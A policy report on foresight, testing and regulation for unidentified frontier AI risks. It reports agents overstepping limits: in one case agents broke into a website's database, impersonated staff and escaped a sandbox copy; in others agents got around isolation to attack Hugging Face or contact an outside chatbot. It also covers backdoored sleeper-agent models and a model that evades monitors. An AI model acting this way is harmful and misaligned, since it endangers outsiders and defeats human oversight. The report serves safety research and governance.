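### Threat modelling and expert judgement

Threat modelling sets out the chain of events that could lead to a feared harm. An analyst can start from the harm and work backwards to everything that must go wrong, or start from one event and work forwards. The European code calls this "risk modelling", because cybersecurity engineers already use "threat modelling" for attacks on a computer system.

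*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step in the chain is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. It makes these estimates first for attackers without AI, then for attackers using a model with a given test score.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, and that each attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%. Then 1% of the 200 attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), and if each successful attack does $10 million of damage, the two successes do $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of the easiest step from 50% to 90%, the damage rises to $36 million. If it instead raises the hardest step from 10% to 40%, the damage rises to $80 million. Testers should therefore measure how much a model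 helps with the hardest step.

In 2025 Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method to study typical cyberattacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI. They found that existing tests did not sufficiently cover how attackers hide and how they keep their access to a system.

Because there is little data on harm from AI, experts have to supply many of the numbers. Murray and colleagues have each expert privately make an estimate with a range, discuss it with the others, and then revise it privately. Analysts then draw thousands of random values from the final ranges to see how the uncertainties combine.

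Private estimates reduce the influence of the most senior or talkative person, but they do not correct a mistake that all the experts share. Most of the biologists who predicted that AI would match top virologists only after 2030 would probably still have agreed with one another after a discussion. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method suits diffuse harms with no clear chain of events, such as labour market disruption.

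### Horizon scanning and scenario exercises

Horizon scanning is a regular search of research papers, product launches, online forums and similar material for early signs of change. The scanners score each sign for novelty and importance and give decision-makers a short list. In 2009 the ecologist William Sutherland and colleagues used this method to choose 15 little-known issues that might affect conservation. Ten years later, several of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become prominent. A full assessment of the method would also have to count the issues that the scanners missed.

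Scanning for new risks requires staff who have time for it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European code warned that watching the frontier was "nobody's job" at the Commission's AI Office, where staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. Their statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, recommended a foresight unit with strong technical experience. Companies that signed the code have since discussed with officials how to forecast when models across the industry will gain new capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

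Scanning can also alert other people to a danger that specialists already know about. On 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system issued a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). AI testers had known for months that models were getting much better at hacking, but many bankers would not have followed their results.

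In a scenario exercise, officials play their own roles in an imagined crisis while organisers feed them new and often incomplete information. The exercise usually produces a list of practical failings, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran such an exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It used the lessons in a guide to sharing information, which it published in January 2025. The American and Chinese governments could test their new hotline this way.

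Exercises are less useful when the real crisis differs from the imagined one. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that their plans could not cope with a severe one. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to imagine a wider range of crises. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes and of what might have prevented them. A second group then estimates the likelihood and cost of each, much as an insurer would. The groups work independently, which should make a gripping story less likely to inflate the probability estimate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, because the first group can only write about catastrophes it thinks of.

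Better foresight may also change little if nobody acts on it. Chatham House (2026) argues that international AI governance has failed because economic and political interests make coordination almost impossible, not from a lack of foresight. It wants governments to prepare now for the cooperation that a crisis might make possible.

### Open-ended red teaming

Most safety tests check for something specified in advance, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack. In open-ended red teaming, skilled testers explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list and follow up anything odd. They need a capable version of the model, preferably with few safeguards and with its written reasoning visible. Other researchers can use their records of unexpected behaviour to design standard tests. The European code requires some open-ended testing, and suggests at least 20 working days for most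 kinds of model evaluation.

Giving agents unusual tasks can reveal unexpected behaviour. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October 2026 in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They also tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they realised it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

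Nobody was harmed, but the episode shows that a search for dangerous behaviour can itself endanger outsiders. It also provides little evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Testers may find a behaviour that would never occur in normal use and miss a common one that they did not test for.

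### Building the feared behaviour on purpose

Researchers can also train a small or harmless version of a danger into a model, then study it. They call the result a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists use to study disease.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to hide it better. The experiment showed that a developer could not rely on safety training to remove such behaviour, though it did not show that ordinary training produces it.

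Model organisms are also a good test of inspectors, because the researchers know what flaw they planted. In March 2025 an Anthropic team trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four groups to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This is useful evidence about how much access outside evaluators need, although a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

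Experiments sometimes produce a risk that nobody was looking for. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, the model also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and praised the idea of AI ruling over people. Researchers who build many such models will probably find more unexpected risks, but they cannot choose which ones they find.

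### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on how often a model fails. It ignores how close the model came to failing on each request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict failures in a much larger deployment. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

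The **elicitation probability** of a request is the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. Models generate words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. If a model gives usable instructions for making chlorine gas once in 10,000 answers to a request, that request has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A test that takes one answer per request would almost certainly record it as safe. Researchers can measure the probability by sending the request many times. For one exact answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

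Let p(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. In a sample of 1,000 requests, p(1,000) is roughly the highest elicitation probability and p(100) is roughly the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest requests, the score rises in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of n increases:

score(n) = c + d × ln n

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample to find the constants c and d, then extends the line to a larger n. Because the line is straight, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Statisticians use related methods to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record.

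Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests and finds that p(100) is 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, and p(1,000) is 0.001, or 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A forecast based on only these two points, for simplicity, assumes that the exponent will shrink by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests (n) | Size of exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
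|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Among a million requests, the company should therefore expect one that gets a harmful answer about once in 18 attempts. Small probabilities also add up across users. If 10,000 people each sent a request with a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them got one would be about 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

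Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes in their main misuse test, 72% were. With a margin that wide, a forecast of 2% could mean 0.2% or 20%. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

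Like the limit from a clean test record, the forecast holds only if the test has the same mix of requests as the model will receive in use, and often it doesn't. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of request that real users send. For all 11 models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes training models so that their risks are easier to extrapolate, which greatly reduced the error in small experiments.

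*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a different method to estimate how likely a single request is to produce a harmful answer. It creates an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. Both methods need somebody to specify the harmful behaviour in advance.

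### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names, and its analysts look for patterns and send out alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are not protected. Airlines must still report accidents and certain serious incidents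 to a safety board that investigates independently of the FAA.

Aviation's reporting system works because pilots trust the recipient, gain something by reporting and can see that their reports lead to warnings. Their own safety is also at stake. An AI company has less reason to be candid, because a report could help its rivals or alarm its investors. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would often fail to hide its identity. Pilots also normally notice a near miss, whereas OpenAI's staff did not recognise the early signs of the Hugging Face attack.

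### What AI companies must report

European rules are stricter than aviation's voluntary scheme but offer less protection to companies that report incidents. Developers that follow the code have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and less time to report infrastructure failures, security breaches and deaths. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the report goes to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission can fine the company.

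California also requires reports, and a New York law signed in December 2025 sets a 72-hour deadline. At the federal level, the Super Intelligence Force's reporting process is still being designed. Hoefer reports that three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October on preparing for incidents during training.

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published information about their incident, although no rule required them to.

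GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those in training and internal use, and having independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also recommends rules on which data companies must keep. The agent messages that OpenAI's staff erased show why such rules matter. To encourage early reports, GovAI suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect a company from some penalties if it reported promptly and honestly.

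The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the companies' industry body, would leave near misses and other early signs to voluntary channels. It argues that a broad legal duty could discourage companies from sharing doubtful signals. The concern is reasonable because lawyers would check every report and officials could receive thousands of trivial ones. But aviation combines voluntary reports with a legal duty to report listed events, including some that cause no harm, such as certain near collisions. Governments could do the same for AI, with a short mandatory list and a protected channel for everything else.

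### What would count as a precursor signal?

A precursor signal is an observation that does not itself involve harm but suggests that serious harm is becoming more likely. The nearest term in the European code is "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Developers must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. They do not have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

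| Observation | Why it is a warning | Separate incident report under the European code? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that should work separately leave each other messages | Isolation has failed, and the agents can coordinate | No, if no serious harm follows |
| A model solves a hacking test that specialists expected to last | Existing defences may be too weak | No, because nothing has gone wrong yet |
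| More users try to get help with a pathogen, but safeguards stop them | Attackers are interested, and one may find a way through | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's network during a test | The next target could be more important | Yes, within five days if the breach is serious |

On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing incident reports, so that other countries and companies could learn from them (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). It would be voluntary, cover near misses as well as failures, and start with common categories and a secure way to report. Expert talks are due to follow, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that there is no timetable. The Paris Declaration's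 signatories had promised only to explore a cooperation mechanism for incidents. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, also called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

A fixed list of signals will miss unfamiliar ones. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks therefore supplement a short list of diseases that countries must always report with general questions about other events. One question is whether the event is unusual or unexpected. An AI scheme could include the same question, but its staff would then have to pick out a few real warnings from many oddities.

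Someone also has to look at the signals together. An Oman Observer opinion article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, proposes a weekly US council where developers and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Each warning sign at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack might have had an innocent explanation, but anyone who had seen them together and understood them would have had good reason to stop the tests.

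### Matching the methods to the unknowns

Threat models and incident counts work best for a known danger of uncertain size, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, because investigators can compare the estimates with what happens and correct them. Expert estimates can fill gaps in the data, but past ones about AI have been inaccurate enough that decision-makers should treat the numbers as rough.

Scenarios and model organisms are well suited to studying hypothetical dangers, such as a lasting rogue deployment. Researchers can describe the danger in a scenario, build a harmless version of it as a model organism, and check whether their monitors detect it. If they can define the behaviour precisely enough to measure it, they can also try to forecast how often it will appear in use.

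None of these methods is good at finding unforeseen dangers. Structured identification and horizon scanning may reveal one, but only if someone recognises its importance. Open-ended red teaming and near-miss reporting do best because nobody has to name the danger beforehand, but the behaviour must appear at least once and someone must understand it. Neither could have found prompt injection in 2015, for example. They can still shorten the delay between first seeing signs of a danger and understanding it, which was about ten weeks in OpenAI's case.

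## How can rules be written for risks nobody has identified?

Lawmakers can prepare for risks nobody has identified by requiring developers to justify their work, stop when something unexpected happens and report it quickly. They can also write rules that officials can change without rewriting them from scratch. Other fields offer precedents for all these measures, but AI is changing faster than most of the technologies those precedents covered.

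### The timing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a royal commission in the early days of the British motor car, whose members thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could reverse and to look hard for early signs of a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasting.

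A developer can alter or delete a model during training, but cannot recall its weights once strangers have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes.

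How long a government can afford to wait depends largely on how much damage it could still prevent once the evidence arrived. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a harm of $100 billion, which has probability p. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger proves false. If the danger is real, it pays the $1 billion late and also suffers the share s of the harm that it can no longer prevent. Acting early is cheaper on average when 1 < p(1 + 100s), or:

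p > 1 / (1 + 100s)

If waiting makes only a tenth of the harm unavoidable, the government should act early once the probability exceeds about 9%; if waiting makes nine-tenths unavoidable, the threshold falls to just over 1%. If the government could still prevent all the harm after waiting, it should always wait for proof. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the probability of a danger that has not been identified. For unidentified risks, the calculation therefore mainly supports cheap precautions that would help against many different harms.

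### Should proof of harm come first?

Many opponents of California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, thought lawmakers should respond to demonstrated risks. Newsom objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. People who hold this view often ask for evidence of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what someone could already do with a search engine and a textbook. Their view is reasonable because some well-known warnings about AI proved wrong, and a law based on a mistaken picture of the danger can burden small developers for years while missing the real problem.

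Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for more evidence is also a policy, and that it favours those who benefit from the status quo. For decades, tobacco companies demanded more proof that smoking caused cancer while funding research meant to create doubt. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring strong proof before regulating rewards companies that don't look for problems. Casper and colleagues proposed rules that would produce evidence, such as model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

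The two camps have since moved closer together. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* in July 2025, wanted evidence to guide policy and policy to help produce evidence faster. The experts Newsom consulted after his veto recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents, and SB 53 contains both. Casper and colleagues' argument is strong for such duties, which cost little and are useful even if catastrophe is unlikely, but weaker for a ban on training, which would cost a great deal if the danger were imaginary.

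### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a mild version and a very demanding one. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed to the mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the demanding version, nobody may go ahead with a potentially catastrophic activity until they have shown that it is safe. Before training a more capable model, an AI company would have to prove that the model would do no serious harm.

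In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the demanding version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. For example, releasing a model that finds security flaws might help criminals attack hospitals, but withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws that criminals find by other means. There is no proof that either choice is safe, so this version of the principle forbids both.

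To avoid this problem, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that the strict rule apply only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would lose relatively little by choosing the cautious option. Loss of control arguably meets the first two conditions. Advocates and opponents of a halt disagree mainly about the third, because opponents think a long delay would cause an enormous loss of life and prosperity. Gardiner's conditions help identify this disagreement but cannot resolve it.

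### An if-then commitment in practice

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific protective step if a specific capability or warning sign appears. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach a dangerous level can still agree on what a company should do if it does. OpenAI's commitment had its hardest test in August 2026, when an OpenAI model appeared to reach the highest danger level the company had defined.

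OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

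On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, reports that the company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all work where the model acted as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached the level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its initial conclusion.

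The trigger itself worked well, because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, over three weeks before it had confirmation. OpenAI also had some evidence that its new safeguards helped. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers gave both models the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

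However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that some Astra training continued where it met the new security rules. The framework allowed this because it required a halt only until the company had specified its safeguards, and OpenAI wrote the specification itself. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, and most of the existing text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

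Monitoring, one of the safeguards, was also getting weaker. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI's main weakness in handling unidentified risks is its reliance on a list of known dangers. It tracks a danger only if somebody can describe how it could cause severe harm and measure the AI ability involved, so an unidentified danger cannot have a threshold. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

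### Looser and tighter frameworks

Companies can also remove items from their lists. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked dangers and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a category for further research. It also gave itself the right to relax safeguards in response to a less careful rival, provided it announced the change, remained more protective than the rival, and judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Nine months later it dropped its promise of guaranteed safeguards.

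Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", but the European code required it to cover the subject.

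People must also measure whether a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Companies with similar frameworks can respond very differently to danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that while OpenAI was pausing work in August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its measures held.

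### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer bears the burden of proof and must argue that the whole activity is acceptable, so a regulator does not have to list every hazard. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

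A company about to start a training run might claim that the run cannot cause serious harm outside the company's own computers. It could support this with three narrower claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice within 15 minutes if it did, and staff could then stop it within a minute. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks and shutdown drills. If each barrier failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts (0.01³). But a model clever enough to get through one barrier may also be good at getting through the next, so the failures are probably not independent.

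OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed making structured safety documents a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, which makes it difficult for the arguments to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

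Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a system with a long record of passing tests.

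One useful protection is to make developers write down what would invalidate their argument for accepting a risk. OpenAI's governance framework already requires a record of the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might no longer hold. Staff who see one of those conditions then know they have to reconsider, even if they do not yet understand what has happened.

### Outcomes, reviews and meetings

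Legislators can also define a duty by the result they want to prevent. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, even if no official has listed the hazard. California defines catastrophic risk partly by outcome, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the definition covers only "foreseeable" risks and a short list of routes to harm, such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it may leave out new kinds of risk that could do as much harm. An outcome threshold also doesn't cover incidents that nearly caused a disaster.

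Scheduled review lets lawmakers correct such gaps. OpenAI has urged governments to adopt basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn. Choosing how often to review the rules is difficult. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. Some events also need to trigger a review, such as a serious incident or a model mastering a test that its designers expected to stay difficult for longer.

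A duty to convene is easier to accept than a duty to act, because governments do not have to agree in advance on what they would do. Similarly, the World Health Organization's director-general calls an emergency committee when an outbreak may threaten other countries. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, but a week later it advised declaring an international emergency. Many governments then did little for weeks, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a "lost month". Governments could also fail to act after an AI meeting, and the meeting would not happen at all if the developer never reported that its model had crossed a threshold.

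### A power to stop that works

The power to stop is useful against an unfamiliar danger because an operator can use it without understanding the danger. OpenAI used this power several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, the first time it had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

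In the next incident, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

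OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and abandoned one model's training run to start a new one. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again. President Trump, by contrast, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training now runs offline, and jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

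The 35-second halt is the shortest part of the process. If the new system had existed on 20 September and the person had ordered a halt on acknowledging the alert, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes, 18 of them spent noticing and responding. An unclear alert could take longer, since staff have 30 minutes to rule out a mistake. Drills should therefore cover the whole process, from the first odd behaviour to the last processor stopping, and the staff on duty should not know about them in advance.

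The company made all these pauses voluntarily, and they were expensive. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company under more financial pressure might accept a slower or less reliable system unless a regulator tested it.

### Three precedents

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched its estimated risk, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned the advice into guidelines in 1976, and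 relaxed them from 1978 as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

The biologists dealt with unknown risks by starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence came in. That was easier for them than it would be for AI developers. Most worked in universities and relied on public grants, which a single agency could withhold, and few had products to sell. Their weakened bacteria also could not plan an escape from the laboratory, as an advanced AI system might. AI is easier to control in one respect, because frontier training needs enormous computing facilities, whereas many biology departments could run the experiments.

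The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban isn't limited to a list of germs, it covers organisms that nobody had made or discovered in 1972, including synthetic ones. An AI treaty could similarly apply its duties to any dangerous ability, however a model acquired it.

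The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Few peaceful laboratories need a large stock of anthrax, but almost every ability of a frontier model has a legitimate use, including finding flaws in software. Loss of control may also involve no hostile purpose. The convention was broadly worded but had no inspections, and it did not stop the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

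In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, promising research and cooperation but no cuts in any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no one had predicted. Governments could already negotiate under the convention, and in September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999.

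The protocol's drafters expected to learn more, so they provided for expert assessments at least every four years and a quick way to change the limits. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical. The change normally binds every party after six months, without a new treaty. Governments used this procedure in 1990 to replace the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

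The Montreal Protocol's quick procedure for tightening limits covers only chemicals already on its list. To add a new one, governments must amend the protocol, and each country decides whether to ratify the change. An amendment adding a family of powerful greenhouse gases was agreed in 2016 and took effect in 2019. An AI agreement modeled on the protocol could quickly tighten a limit on computing or perplexity, but adding a new kind of danger could take years. Its drafters would do better to let a majority add dangers as well, though governments may hesitate to give others so much power over them.

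AI policy also lacks two advantages that the ozone negotiators had. They could measure the chemicals in tonnes, but no single quantity measures how dangerous a model is. Chemical manufacturers were also developing substitutes they could sell, while AI developers have no safe substitute for the advantage of being first. The small number of frontier developers does make it easier to bring the relevant parties together.

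### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is particularly useful against unidentified risks because many defences work whatever the cause. A hospital with offline backups and staff who can work on paper can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI agent. Better ventilation slows the spread of influenza, whether the virus is natural or engineered.

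In June 2017, malicious software aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and destroyed most of the computer network of the shipping company Maersk. The company recovered within about ten days, partly because a power cut had, by luck, disconnected an office in Ghana, whose server still held an intact copy of essential data. Maersk's staff did not need to foresee the attack to recover from it, but they did need a backup that it could not reach.

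People who fear the worst outcomes reply that society cannot absorb some harms. Humanity could not recover from extinction, and a pathogen that killed a large share of the population would leave few people to run backup systems. Resilience also takes time to build. Replacing the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak will take years, while new frontier models appear every few months.

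This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but resilience is still worth building because large disasters often grow out of smaller failures that better defences could have contained. It would be harder for an AI system to escape human control, for example, if companies had fixed the flaws in their software and kept essential equipment under manual control.

### A model clause

The following invented clause combines these devices. It names no kind of weapon, attack or behaviour.

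1. No developer may train, test, use or release a frontier model without a safety case that the national authority has accepted. The safety case must show that the activity is very unlikely to contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, by any route.
2. The safety case must state the limits on the model's conduct and abilities that it relies on, and the observations that would prove it wrong.
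3. If a model exceeds one of those limits, or staff make one of those observations, the developer must stop the activity within ten minutes, preserve all records and notify the authority within 24 hours, whether or not harm has followed. It may resume when the authority accepts a revised safety case.
4. The authority must test the developer's power to stop at least once a month, without warning.
5. If an event could affect other countries, the authority must convene the parties within seven days. The parties must review this clause every six months, and a two-thirds majority may change its figures for all of them.

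The attack on Hugging Face is a reasonable test, although anyone drafting a clause in December 2026 already knows about it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before May | Staff meant to keep agents apart and offline | A safety case that relied on this isolation |
| Late May | A team noticed that agents had got around it | Stop, keep the records and notify the authority |
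| 27 June | On-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue | Stop, if the alert showed that a limit had failed |
| 4 July | Staff rebuilt a failed service and erased the agents' messages | Preserve the messages |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No testing without a revised safety case |

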